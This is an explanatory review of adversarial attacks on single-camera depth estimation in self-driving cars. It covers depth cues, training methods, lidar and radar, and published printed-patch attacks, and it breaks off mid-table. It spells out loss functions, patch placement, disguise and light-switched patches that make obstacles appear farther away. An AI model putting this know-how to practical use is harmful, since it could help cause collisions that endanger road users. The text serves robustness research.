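# Adversarial attacks on single-camera depth estimation and multi-sensor fusion in autonomous driving

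## How cars estimate distance, and what an adversarial attack is

A self-driving car needs to know how far away nearby objects are to brake or steer sensibly. Some cars rely on cameras alone and use a neural network to estimate distance from the images. Others add lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves, and then combine the data (sensor fusion).

An adversarial attack on a self-driving car is a deliberate change to its surroundings, or to the signals that reach its sensors, that makes the software compute a wrong distance, miss an obstacle or report one that does not exist. The attacker can use a printed sheet on the back of a van, projected light or a false laser echo. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, believed they were the first to attack single-camera depth estimation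 in real scenes. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025. Most of the studies target one sensor at a time, and only a few test whether a second kind of sensor would expose an attack on the first, as many engineers expect.

### Why one image does not determine distance

Monocular depth estimation means predicting the distance of every pixel from a single camera image. The result is a depth map, an image whose pixel values are distances instead of colours. The trouble is that a pixel records the direction, colour and brightness of the light that arrived, and nothing about how far the light had travelled. An object of height H at distance Z covers

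h = f × H / Z

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Doubling both H and Z leaves h unchanged. With a focal length of 721 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall at 20 m covers 54 pixels, and so does a 3 m lorry at 40 m or a 75 cm model car at 10 m. For this reason Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, call the problem ill-posed: scenes of different sizes can produce the same image. The lens adds an ambiguity of its own, because a nearby object under a short focal length can look like a distant one under a long focal length.

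A network therefore needs clues from outside geometry, and psychologists had already catalogued the ones that people use. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, list position in the image, occlusion, texture density, converging parallel lines, apparent size, shading, focus blur and the bluish haze over very distant things. They expected only two of these to matter for obstacles in KITTI, a collection of street recordings from a car with cameras and a laser scanner on its roof, which much of this research uses. One is apparent size. If the network has in effect stored how tall cars are, the formula above gives Z = f × H / h. The other is the height in the image at which the obstacle touches the road:

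Z = f × Y / (y − y_h)

Here Y is the height of the camera above the road, y is the image row of the contact point, and y_h is the row of the horizon. The formula works without any knowledge of the object, but only if the road is flat and the camera's height and tilt stay the same.

To test which formula better describes real networks, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into free spaces in other images, at one to three times their original distance. In one set of images, they changed both size and position, as real distance would. In another, they moved the car up the image without shrinking it, and in a third, they shrank it but kept its wheels on the same image row. They ran four published networks on all three sets. When only the position changed, the networks still estimated the distance roughly. When only the size changed, none of the four changed its estimate,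 even for a car shrunk to a third of its size.

That reliance causes errors when the camera tilts. For a camera 1.65 m above the road with a focal length of 721 pixels, an error of 10 pixels in the horizon's position (about 0.8 degrees of tilt) makes an object at 20 m appear to be at 24 m, and one at 40 m appear to be at 60 m. Van Dijk and de Croon found that all four networks only partly corrected for tilt. In MonoDepth, the network they examined most closely, the estimated horizon moved 0.60 pixels for each pixel the true horizon moved.

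They also tested what makes MonoDepth detect an obstacle. When they pasted a refrigerator and a dog onto the road, the depth map showed only flat road surface. Both objects appeared once the experimenters painted a black shadow underneath, although the refrigerator appeared only up to the gap between its doors. Removing the whole interior of a car made no significant difference, but removing its bottom and side edges made it vanish from the depth map. A completely black bottom edge at least 13 pixels thick was enough to bring the average estimated distance within 10 per cent of the value for a realistic object. Almost every car in KITTI has a dark shadow under it, so training never penalised the network for relying on shadows.

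Newer networks rely less on the ground contact point. The follow-up *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats the experiments on DPT, which uses the transformer architecture that now dominates the field. DPT still depends on the ground contact point, but it also uses apparent size, and the refrigerator appears in its depth map with or without a shadow. DPT was also trained on a larger and more varied set of images, so the improvement may come from the data rather than the architecture.

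### From disparity to metres

A second camera removes the ambiguity. Two cameras side by side record the same object at slightly different horizontal positions, and the shift between them, the disparity, shrinks as the object moves away. With d for the disparity in pixels and B for the baseline (the distance between the cameras), depth follows from

Z = f × B / d

Many single-camera networks use this formula as well, because they learned from stereo pairs and output a disparity map, which software then converts into metres. One of the two networks that Yamanaka and colleagues attacked works in this way. The baseline in KITTI is about 0.54 m. With a focal length of 721 pixels, f × B comes to 389, so a disparity of 19.5 pixels means 20 m and a disparity of 15.0 pixels means 26 m. An attacker who removes 4.5 pixels of disparity has moved the car ahead 6 m further away. The same 4.5 pixels do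 much more harm at longer range:

| True distance | Disparity | Estimate after losing 4.5 pixels | Estimate after gaining 4.5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 38.9 px | 11.3 m | 9.0 m |
| 20 m | 19.5 px | 26 m | 16.2 m |
| 40 m | 9.7 px | 74 m | 27.4 m |
| 80 m | 4.9 px | over 1,000 m | 41.6 m |

*Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) gives the formula behind the table for small errors. The depth error equals Z² / (f × B) times the disparity error, so it grows with the square of the distance. A one-pixel disparity error causes a depth error of about 1 m at 20 m and about 4 m at 40 m. Large errors are also asymmetric, since underestimating disparity increases the estimated distance more than overestimating it by the same amount reduces it.

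Depth estimates can score well on pixel accuracy and still have large errors in distance. The KITTI stereo benchmark counts a pixel as correct if its estimated disparity is within three pixels of the true value. *Stereo Matching by Training a Convolutional Neural Network to Compare Image Patches* (2015) points out that this tolerance amounts to 3 cm at a distance of 2 m but 80 cm at 10 m. At 20 m, it allows an overestimate of more than 3.5 m.

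The contact-point formula has the same form as the disparity formula, with the camera's height above the road in place of the baseline. A pattern that shifts the point where an obstacle appears to meet the road by a few image rows would therefore cause the same kind of error, which is small at close range and grows with distance.

### How the networks learn depth

In supervised training, engineers pair each camera image with distances from a lidar on the same vehicle and adjust the network until its predictions match. The simplest measure of mismatch is the average absolute difference over all pixels that have a lidar value. According to Liu and colleagues, only about 5 per cent of the pixels in a KITTI image have one. For the other pixels, the network predicts whatever distances its training made plausible. Liu and colleagues also describe lidar labels as noisy, particularly for distant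 or moving objects.

Because absolute scale is the hardest part, many researchers use a loss that partly forgives errors of scale. With dᵢ for the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and the true depth at pixel i, the loss over n pixels is

(1/n) Σ dᵢ² − (λ/n²) (Σ dᵢ)²

Suppose a network predicts exactly twice the true distance for everything. Then every dᵢ equals ln 2, and with λ = 1 the two terms cancel, so the penalty is zero. With a smaller λ, part of the penalty remains. Networks trained with λ = 1 or a similar loss produce relative depth, which captures the proportions of a scene but not distances in metres. A braking system needs those distances, called metric depth, and has to get them from another source.

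Self-supervised training does not need lidar. In *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency*, Godard, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2016) trained MonoDepth on stereo pairs. The network receives only the left image and predicts disparities, which are the horizontal shifts between matching pixels in the two images. The training software uses these disparities to rebuild one image of the pair from the other, and training reduces the difference between the rebuilt image and the real one. Training also penalizes disagreement between the disparity maps for the left and right views. After training, the network needs only one camera.

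Ordinary video can take the place of the second camera. One network predicts depth, and another predicts how the camera moved between two frames. Software uses the predicted depth to place each pixel at a point in 3D, then uses the predicted movement to project that point into the neighbouring frame. If both predictions are right, the colours match. But doubling both every depth and the distance the camera moved would put each point on the same pixel, so video from one camera cannot determine the scale. Moving traffic also breaks the assumption that only the camera moves, and Monodepth2, a widely used network of this type, masks out many of the affected pixels.

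None of these procedures specifies which cues a network should use. The network can lower its error by using anything in the training images that reliably accompanies a distance, including the shadow under a car. Yamanaka and colleagues argue that this dependence on features other than depth makes single-camera estimation so vulnerable to attack.

Large pretrained depth models are trained on much more data. Depth Anything (2024), an influential example, started from a general-purpose vision network and used 1.5 million labelled and 62 million unlabelled images. Its second version, also from 2024, trained a teacher network on synthetic images, whose depth labels are exact. To give distances in metres, these models need the camera's focal length or a substitute for it. Metric3D (2023) converts every image to match a standard virtual camera, UniDepth (2024) infers the camera's properties from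 the image, and Depth Pro estimates the focal length with a separate output. Newer members of these families include Depth Anything 3 (2025), which accepts any number of views, and Depth Pro 2 (2026), which is designed to produce metric depth that stays consistent over time.

Depth-estimation models can fail even without an attacker. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent architectures on 4,406 images from seven indoor and outdoor datasets. They counted an image as a failure if the estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for fewer than half of its pixels. The best model failed on 7.7 per cent of images, averaged over the datasets. In 78.8 per cent of failures across all models, the estimate had the right shape for the scene and only the scale was wrong.

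When the experimenters supplied the true camera parameters, 92.8 per cent of the KITTI driving images caused no failure in any of the 11 architectures. On DDAD, another driving dataset, the share was only 38.0 per cent, even though five of the architectures had trained on it. Just 0.3 per cent of DDAD images caused six or more architectures to fail, so most of the failures there were specific to particular models. An attacker usually wants a different kind of error from these ordinary ones. One known length in the scene can in principle correct a global error of scale, but it cannot correct the distance of a single van that appears 6 m too far away on an otherwise correct road.

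Larger models still rely on learned appearances. The benchmark in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) consists of scenes that look three-dimensional but are not, and they consistently misled current single-camera models. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) adds 468 indoor and outdoor illusions created by texture, and attributes the false depth to the models' heavy dependence on statistical regularities. Changing only the surroundings of a nearly flat surface could make the models predict false structure on it. Ordinary stereo matching handles many such pictures very well, because the texture of a flat print lines up between two viewpoints as a flat surface should. No one designed these illusions to fool a particular network, so they give a fair idea of the weaknesses an attacker can start from.

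### What lidar and radar measure

A lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and measures how long each reflection takes to return. The light travels the distance twice, so the distance equals the speed of light times the delay, divided by two. The echo from an object 20 m away arrives after about 133 billionths of a second, and a timing error of 10 billionths of a second changes the measured distance by 1.5 m. The scan produces a set of 3D points called a point cloud. The laser scanner on the KITTI car has 64 beams, turns ten times a second and measures distance to about 2 cm. This measurement doesn't depend on learned knowledge of how big cars are, so a printed picture of a road does not produce the point cloud of a real road.

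Lidar also has weaknesses. Its points are farther apart at longer distances. At the KITTI scanner's angular step of 0.09 degrees, neighbouring points on one beam's path are about 8 cm apart at 50 m and 16 cm apart at 100 m. Transparent and highly reflective surfaces produce noisy distance readings or none. A point cloud also has no colour, so it doesn't show whether a traffic light is red or green. Lidar measures distance by detecting light that returns to the sensor, so an attacker can inject false points by sending light to it. Khan and colleagues name this as the sensor's characteristic weakness.

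Automotive radar transmits a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily, and mixes the echo with the signal it is sending at that moment. Because the echo arrives late, the two differ in frequency, by an amount that grows with the object's distance. The radar also uses a series of these sweeps to measure how fast the object approaches or recedes, which neither a single photograph nor a single ordinary lidar scan can supply. Radar keeps working in fog and rain, but its angular resolution is coarse, so it may detect something at 60 m without clearly showing its shape or which lane it is in. Conventional automotive radar does not measure elevation, though newer "4D" units do.

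Cameras deliver the finest detail for the least money and read signs, lights and lane markings, but they perform poorly in the dark.

### Which cars carry which sensors

Papers on attacks often cite, as motivation, the claim that Tesla uses monocular depth estimation. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page, as of July 2026, does list "semantic segmentation, object detection and monocular depth estimation" among the tasks of the networks that process each camera's images. The page also describes separate bird's-eye-view networks, which take video from all cameras and output the road layout and 3D objects directly in a top-down grid.

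That second stage probably addresses an older problem. According to second-hand notes on the company's presentation, *Tesla AI Day* (2021), predictions that looked good in the camera image turned out badly once engineers projected them into the top-down view, because the projection needs an accurate depth at every pixel. The common claim is correct, but it does not establish that a Tesla brakes on the basis of a single-camera depth map. The page is undated and does not specify how much weight the per-camera depth now has. An experiment that fools a public depth network is therefore evidence about a Tesla only by analogy.

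Tesla bases its driving system on cameras, and the page describing it mentions neither lidar nor radar. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, combines cameras with lidar and radar. Khan and colleagues treat combining all three as relatively standard for autonomous road vehicles, but note that many prefer cameras for their low cost. They give no breakdown by manufacturer. Carmakers change sensors between model years, so a result from one vehicle applies more to its hardware generation than to its brand.

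### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formulation for image classifiers, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an image x that makes the model's output for x + δ differ from its output for x. The size of the change can mean the number of altered pixels, their combined change, or the largest change to any one pixel.

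Researchers still debate why tiny changes are enough to fool a model. One explanation uses a simplified model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, the result rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each change is almost invisible, but a KITTI image has more than 400,000 pixels, so the total effect can be large. Other researchers attribute the problem to training data that cover too little of what a model will encounter.

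Changing every pixel of an image requires access to the car's software. A physical attack instead alters the scene, usually with an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern optimised to make a network err when it appears in the camera's view. A patch can be clearly visible to people. It covers only part of the image, so it changes those pixels more than an attack spread across the whole image would.

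A depth network outputs distances instead of categories, so the attacker has no wrong label to aim for and picks a wrong distance instead. Yamanaka and colleagues do this by searching for the patch P that minimises

Σ | d_t − F(I with T(P) in place) |

over the pixels that the patch covers. F is the depth network, I is a street image, d_t is the distance that the attacker wants (they tried 3 m and 150 m), and T is a transformation that mimics how a camera would record the printed sheet. They leave the network's weights fixed and compute how each pixel of the patch affects the output. Then they nudge the patch in the helpful direction and repeat. An attack with a chosen outcome like this is *targeted*; an untargeted attack accepts any error.

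The transformation T matters because a pattern that works only from one exact position under one exact light is useless on a road. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, in which the attacker optimises the average result over many simulated viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions. At each training step, Yamanaka and colleagues draw new random values for brightness, contrast, noise and size, rotate the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, and move its corners to imitate an oblique view. They also penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur. The resulting patch is robust only within the simulated range. Only an outdoor test can show whether rain on the print or a much steeper angle would defeat it.

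Computing how each pixel affects the output requires the network's weights. An attack designed with access to the model's internals is a white-box attack, and one designed without it is a black-box attack. A black-box attacker can send the model many inputs and watch the outputs, or train a substitute network and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the original. Guesmi and colleagues call attacks that carry over from one model to another "grey-box", though many authors call them black-box. Researchers can download the weights of most published depth networks, but car manufacturers keep theirs secret, so white-box results show the most a well-informed attacker could achieve.

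Nearly all of these studies report two numbers. The first, mean depth error, is the average difference between the depths predicted with and without the attack over the target region, in metres or per cent. In the example above, the car's predicted distance changes from 20 m to 26 m, so the mean depth error is 6 m, or 30 per cent. An error in metres needs to be read alongside the starting distance, because 6 m is serious at 20 m but minor at 80 m. The average can also hide an uneven effect, since displacing half of the car by 12 m and leaving the other half unchanged gives the same 6 m. It also excludes any error that was there before the attack, because it compares the network's prediction under attack with its own earlier prediction.

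Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error, which each study defines for itself. A shift in estimated distance from 20 m to 26 m counts as a success if the study requires an error above 25 per cent, but not if it requires the obstacle to disappear. Success rates from two papers are therefore comparable only when their criteria match. A success rate also does not measure whether a car would have hit anything, because that depends on the car's speed, how long the error lasts and how the rest of the driving software responds.

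## Printed patches on an obstacle

The simplest way to attack a car that relies on cameras is to stick a printed sheet on something the car should not hit. The attacker computes the pattern beforehand and never has to touch the victim's car. The danger depends largely on how far beyond its own edges the sheet can change the depth map. If a patch covering one ninth of a van's rear changes only its own pixels, the rest of the rear still appears at the right distance, and the driving software may well brake for it. If the error spreads across the van, little or no part of the van appears at the right distance, and the software may not brake.

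### How an attacker makes a patch

Later attackers still follow the basic procedure of Yamanaka and colleagues, who chose a target depth, pasted the randomly transformed pattern into street images, and adjusted its pixels until the network's estimate approached the target. Most aim for the greatest distance the network can output, because an obstacle is most dangerous when it seems far away. Yamanaka and colleagues went through 22,600 KITTI images 40 times, eight images at a time, which comes to about 113,000 updates of a 256-by-256-pixel pattern.

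Besides the depth error, the total that attackers minimise includes penalties for patterns that would print badly, blur in a camera or look suspicious:

L = L_depth + α L_print + β L_smooth + γ L_natural

The weights α, β and γ set how much each penalty counts, and attackers find them by trial and error. Each study below uses some version of most of the four terms, but none uses all four in exactly this form.

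The depth term is the sum from the previous section, which measures the gap between target and predicted depth, taken over a region R of the image. The choice of R matters most in the formula. Yamanaka and colleagues set R to the patch.

For printability, let C be the set of colours that a printer can produce and p(i, j) the colour of one patch pixel:

L_print = Σ min | p(i, j) − c |, where c is the closest colour in C

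This sum is zero if the printer can reproduce every pixel. Without it, the optimisation can produce colours that change when printed, so the patch no longer works.

The smoothness term compares each pixel with the one below it and the one beside it:

L_smooth = Σ √( (p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))² )

A uniform grey patch scores zero, while a checkerboard of single black and white pixels scores √2 per pixel, the maximum for a greyscale pattern. A camera several metres away would blur the checkerboard into grey, so an attack that depended on it would fail outdoors. The last term, for natural appearance, differs between studies.

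### A patch that changes only its own area

Yamanaka and colleagues attacked two networks. The first was trained to reproduce the disparity maps of a stereo system. The second was trained on measured distances and was among the best on the KITTI benchmark. The printed patches worked well against the first network, even when tilted by 15 degrees either way, but much less well against the second. A patch meant to look 150 m away to the second network had almost no effect near the bottom of the image, though the estimated distance came closer to the target when the patch was near the top. The researchers linked this to the network's heavy reliance on vertical position, which van Dijk and de Croon had also found in four other networks. A patch therefore has to overcome the distance that its position in the image implies.

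Attackers could fool both networks with a single pattern by training it on both at once, using the sum of the two depth losses. A pattern trained only on the second network hardly affected the first, although it looked much like the jointly trained one, so visual similarity to a working patch is a poor guide to whether another patch will work.

In all these trials, the error stayed in and around the patch. To find out why, Yamanaka and colleagues calculated how strongly the estimated depth D at each image position (u, v) reacts to the pixels in the patch area:

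H(u, v) = | Σ ∂D(u, v) / ∂I(i, j, c) |, summed over the patch pixels (i, j) and the three colour channels c

The map of H matched the area where the depth actually changed, but this is weaker evidence of a natural limit on a patch's reach than it seems. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the sum, so H shows how the depth map would react to brightening the whole patch area evenly. An optimised pattern brightens some pixels and darkens others, and can have a strong effect where H is close to zero. The depth term also counted only the patch's own pixels, so the pattern was not optimised to cause errors elsewhere.

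A further analysis suggests that the patch makes the depth estimate for that part of the image depend mostly on features inside the patch, and much less on the wide surrounding area that normally helps to determine the distance. Yamanaka and colleagues presented their results as depth maps and gave no average error in metres.

### Moving the whole car

In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022), Cheng, Liang and colleagues enlarged the region R from the patch to the entire obstacle. They photographed a target object, placed the pattern on it, and pasted the object into random street scenes. Their depth term is the average of (1/D)² over all the object's pixels. Minimizing it pushes 1/D, which is proportional to disparity, towards zero, so the object's predicted depth increases towards infinity.

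The pasting follows the geometry of a real road. Combining the two distance formulas in the previous section shows where an object's wheels belong in the image:

y − y_h = (Y / H) × s

Here Y is the height of the camera, H the height of the object, and s the object's apparent height in pixels. With a camera at 1.65 m and a car 1.5 m tall, the wheels should be 59 pixels below the horizon if the car is 20 m away and 30 pixels below it at 40 m. Without this rule, the attackers would train the pattern on cars that float above the road or sink into it. Because the networks depend heavily on the ground contact point, they would react to those scenes quite differently.

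Cheng and colleagues also let the optimisation choose where on the car the patch should go. The difficulty is that a mask with hard edges consists only of ones and zeros, so shifting an edge slightly gives no useful gradient. They replaced it with a soft one:

m(i, j) = ¼ × [1 − tanh(i − t) tanh(i − b)] × [1 − tanh(j − l) tanh(j − r)]

The letters t, b, l and r stand for the top, bottom, left and right borders. Well inside the rectangle, both brackets equal 2 and the mask equals 1; well outside, at least one bracket is 0. The value changes gradually near a border, so the software can calculate whether moving the border would help the attack. The mask first covers the whole object, and a penalty on its width plus its height makes it shrink. At each step, only the border with the largest gradient moves. Shrinking stops once the mask is smaller than a preset share of the object, usually one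 ninth.

Cheng and colleagues disguised the pattern with style transfer, which gives one picture the texture of another. A separate image network extracts features from the patch and a chosen sample, such as rust or dirt, and the optimisation penalises differences in texture between them. Other penalties preserve the content of the original picture and keep the result smooth and photorealistic. The finished patch looks more like a dirty sticker than a block of coloured noise. The researchers did not test whether people notice it, and relied on earlier style-transfer studies to claim that it looks natural.

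The first tests were digital, using 100 KITTI scenes with the object 7 m from the camera. A patch covering one ninth of a car's rear produced a mean depth error of 16.84 m on Monodepth2, 15.23 m on DepthHints and 6.31 m on ManyDepth, a network that can also use neighbouring video frames. The "over 6 metres" in the paper's abstract is therefore the smallest of the three results for cars. Errors for pedestrians were also large, between 10.15 and 14.06 m, but those for a traffic barrier were only 3.57 m on ManyDepth and 4.54 m on DepthHints.

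The patch's position greatly affected the error. Cheng and colleagues divided the car's rear into nine equal regions and optimised a separate patch for each. On Monodepth2, the errors ranged from 3.23 to 14.95 m. The position found with the soft mask produced a larger error than the best of the nine on all three networks. The gain was modest on Monodepth2 and ManyDepth, but the error roughly doubled on DepthHints.

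The most direct evidence about spread comes from an experiment with the two new components switched on and off. A pixel counted as affected only if its depth changed by at least 10 m.

| Depth loss covers | Placement | Mean depth error | Share of car affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch only | Best fixed region | 8.47 m | 23% |
| Patch only | Optimised | 6.38 m | 16% |
| Whole car | Best fixed region | 14.95 m | 52% |
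| Whole car | Optimised | 16.84 m | 65% |

The patch covers about 11 per cent of the rear, so even with the patch-only loss, it affected an area somewhat larger than itself. Including the whole car in the loss more than doubled the affected area. Optimising the patch's placement strengthened the attack with the whole-car loss but weakened it with the patch-only loss.

The error shrank as the car moved further away but stayed above 3 m at every distance from 7 to 35 m. It probably shrank because a distant patch covers far fewer pixels and has less influence on the network. If the patch had removed the same amount of disparity at every distance, the error in metres should have grown as the car moved away. Training with random transformations raised the error by about 41 per cent over training without them.

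### From a wrong depth map to a missed car

Some driving systems turn the depth map into a point cloud and pass it to a detector designed for lidar. Engineers call such a cloud pseudo-lidar. The conversion treats each pixel as a line of sight and places a point on it at the estimated depth Z. For a pixel in column u, with the image centre at column u₀, the sideways position of the point is

X = (u − u₀) × Z / f

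The vertical position follows in the same way, so an error in Z changes all three coordinates. If every pixel of a car at 7 m moved back by the 16.84 m that Cheng and colleagues measured on Monodepth2, a car 1.8 m wide would become 6.1 m wide. With the camera 1.65 m above a flat road, the wheels would end up about 4 m below the surface. The error actually varies across the car, so the shape breaks up as well. A detector that has learned what real cars look like in a point cloud then has little to recognise.

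Cheng and colleagues fed these point clouds to PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, which found the unmodified car in all 100 scenes. With the patch on one ninth of the rear, the detector missed the car in 95 per cent of scenes when the depth came from Monodepth2, 93 per cent with DepthHints and 98 per cent with ManyDepth. With a patch covering a third of the rear, it missed the car every time. ManyDepth had by far the smallest depth error but the highest share of missed cars. A small average depth error therefore does not guarantee safety, because the detector depends on the car's shape in the point cloud as well as its distance.

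For the road test, the researchers drove three routes with a real target vehicle, first without and then with the printed patch, and evaluated five video frames per second:

| | Frames | Mean depth error | Frames in which the detector found the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without patch | 1,291 | 0.64 m | 90.70% |
| With patch | 1,278 | 7.77 m | 5.16% |

The drives included shadows, turns and different light directions, so they provide much stronger evidence than a single photograph. Even on the route where the attack was least effective, the detector found the car in fewer than one frame in ten. But the test used less than nine minutes of video, and consecutive frames look very similar, so the 1,278 frames with the patch are far from independent trials. The researchers ran the detector on recorded frames, and no vehicle used the results to decide whether to brake.

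### How much of the car a patch can move

Later studies made the spread their main aim. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *APARATE*, also wanted a single patch that works on many cars at many distances, whereas Cheng and colleagues had optimised theirs for one photographed object. During training, an ordinary object detector finds the cars in each street image. The software places the patch at the centre of each detected box and counts the whole box in the depth loss, with separate terms inside and outside the patch:

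L_depth = (error inside the patch)² + (error outside the patch)

Squaring the error inside the patch but not outside it is meant to make the optimisation put more weight on the area outside. It does so only where the error inside is below 0.5 on the network's scale, because the gradient of x² is 2x and the gradient of x is 1. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, kept the square inside the patch but used an exponential outside. The gradient of eˣ is eˣ, which is greater than 2x for every x, so an error outside always has a larger gradient than an equal error inside.

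Both groups compared their patches with the earlier ones on Monodepth2. These comparisons are more useful than the headline figures because each uses a single set-up and a single metric. The columns below come from different experiments, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Patch | Share affected, in the APARATE test (close cars) | Share affected, in the shape-varying test | Mean depth error, in the shape-varying test |
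|---|---|---|---|
| Yamanaka and colleagues | 26% | 44% | 1.45 m |
| Cheng and colleagues | 47% | 83% | 7.19 m |
| Guesmi and colleagues | 99% | 96% | 16.68 m |
| Zhao and colleagues | not tested | 98% | 19.18 m |

The order is the same in both tests, which supports the view that the newer losses spread the error further, though the details call for some caution. Zhao and colleagues used the oldest patch as its creators had trained it, for other networks, so its 1.45 m partly reflects a failure to transfer. They made the second patch with Cheng and colleagues' published code, but got less than half of the 16.84 m that Cheng and colleagues had reported for the same network, with a patch of the same relative size and a car at nearly the same distance. The cars and the training settings may have differed.

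The share of the car affected is especially hard to compare between papers because it depends on the threshold for counting a pixel as affected. Cheng and colleagues required a change of 10 m. Zhao and colleagues counted any pixel that changed by more than 0.01, about one per cent of the network's output range. A patch trained only on its own area already affected 95 per cent of the car by this measure, so the 98 per cent for their full method is very weak evidence of spread. (Their printed formula compares the attacked depth with the target depth, while their text describes a change from the original.) The mean error is more informative. It was 7.34 m when they trained on the patch area alone, 17.72 m on the rest of the car alone, and 19.18 m on both (the abstract gives 18 m). Nearly all the extra error therefore comes from including the car's surface outside the patch in training, which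 the experiments of Cheng and colleagues also support.

The varying patch shapes that give the 2024 paper its name had almost no effect on this result. Quadrilateral and rectangular patches both produced an error of 19.18 m, and circular ones 19.27 m. Shape mattered more when the attack aimed to make the car appear as far away as the background behind it, because the target depth then differs from pixel to pixel. In that case, quadrilaterals and circles reached about 11.7 m and rectangles 9.5 m.

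APARATE's abstract claims a mean error of more than 14 m, but its result tables contain no distances in metres. They show changes in a disparity map scaled so that the nearest point in the image is 1 and the farthest is 0. For close cars, the average change was 0.55 on Monodepth2. Guesmi and colleagues interpret this as a 55 per cent change in distance, so that a car at 20 m would appear at 31 m. That conversion is wrong because disparity is inversely proportional to distance. If the nearest point in an image is 5 m away and the farthest is on the horizon, a car at 10 m has a scaled disparity of 0.5, and reducing that by 0.4 puts the car at 50 m. The researchers also equate a scaled disparity of 0.5, their boundary between close and far cars, with a distance of 50 m, but in this example it corresponds to 10 m. Zhao and colleagues measured an error of 16.68 m with their own copy of the patch,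 which makes the claim of more than 14 m plausible, but only for one car at under 7 m.

Guesmi and colleagues ran their tests digitally, on KITTI images. Zhao and colleagues also printed their patches and photographed cars 7 m away, where the errors exceeded 7 m. This is well below the 19.18 m in their digital tests but close to the 7.77 m in Cheng and colleagues' road test. Zhao and colleagues report that strong light washes out the pattern, and that rain, snow and poor visibility also weaken it considerably. Their patches could move a car forwards or backwards in the depth map but not sideways. They suspect that moving it sideways would require a texture over the whole vehicle.

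### Patches that look like pictures

A patch that looks like an ordinary picture could stay in place for a long time. *SAAM* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) starts from a natural image, such as a painting or a poster, and adds a disturbance δ to it. After every update, the software cuts back any change larger than a limit ε, so the picture remains recognisable. A patch covering 1 per cent of the scene scored 0.91 for similarity to the original on a standard measure where 1 means identical. The paper gives two values for ε, 0.3 in the text and 0.03 in the list of settings. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.03 would be hard to see and a change of 0.3 would be obvious, so it is uncertain how well the patch is disguised.

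The attack worked on four networks, causing depth errors of 41 to 57 per cent with patches that covered 0.7 per cent of the image. The paper also reports that the patch affected about 99 per cent of the target region. This figure is not comparable to APARATE's 99 per cent, because the target region here is the patch itself, and both the loss and the metrics exclude all pixels outside it. The scenes are rooms from NYUv2, an indoor dataset, and the authors have household robots as well as cars in mind. SAAM shows that a fairly natural picture can make a network misjudge the depth of the picture itself, but it provides no evidence that such a picture could change the estimated depth of a whole car.

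### A patch that light switches on

An ordinary patch affects every car that passes, so people have more chances to notice that something is wrong. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed pattern that has little effect until someone shines coloured light on it. One colour makes the obstacle seem further away, and another makes it seem closer.

This is possible because coloured light changes the pixel values that the camera records. From the same sheet of paper, the network receives a different image under each colour, and the attackers can optimise for all of them together:

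L = L_unlit + Σ w_k L_k + L_extra

L_unlit keeps the depth estimate correct without the light, each L_k, weighted by w_k, pushes it towards the chosen error under colour k, and L_extra covers robustness and appearance. The same pixels must produce every effect, so each added effect makes the attack harder. Jiang and colleagues also built patches that react to a nearby object, such as a traffic cone, but tested those on other tasks, not depth estimation.

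They count a depth attack as successful if it shifts the estimate by at least 14 per cent, or 1.4 m at a distance of 10 m. A patch counts towards the overall success rate only if it also leaves the estimate correct without the light. In digital tests with full access to the network, that rate ranged from 56 to 85 per cent. These figures cannot be compared with the 93 to 98 per cent in Cheng and colleagues' study, because success there meant that a detector missed the car.

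For the road test, the researchers mounted the patch on the back of a BMW X1 and drove towards it on a closed campus road, once without the patch and then with the patch unlit, under green light and under blue light. The unlit patch was mostly harmless, with Monodepth2's estimates staying within 5 per cent of the true distance in 83 to 88 per cent of frames. Making the car seem closer worked in 67 per cent of frames at the shortest distances and 53 per cent at 9 to 15 m. Making it seem further away, which is the more dangerous error, worked in 46 and 35 per cent at the same distances. The coloured light is harder for the camera to pick up in bright daylight. The test shows that a switchable patch is feasible on a real car, but it was much less reliable than in the digital tests.

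### Which depth networks these attacks have beaten

Cheng and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and the APARATE study all used only three depth estimation models: Monodepth2, DepthHints and ManyDepth. Guesmi and colleagues report that the three share a general encoder-decoder design, and their tests used the same small convolutional network, ResNet18, as the encoder in each. Success on all three is therefore closer to one result on a family of networks than to three independent confirmations.

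Evidence on transformers is thinner. In the SAAM tests, GLPDepth, which has a transformer encoder, was somewhat more resistant than the convolutional networks, with errors of 43 to 49 per cent against 53 to 62 per cent. Jiang and colleagues included MiDaS and Depth Anything, both of which they class as transformer-based, and also tested whether a patch made for one network works on another. The table gives their overall success rates in per cent:

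| Patch made for | Tested on Monodepth2 | Tested on ManyDepth | Tested on MiDaS | Tested on Depth Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 84.8 | 18.5 | 0 | 0 |
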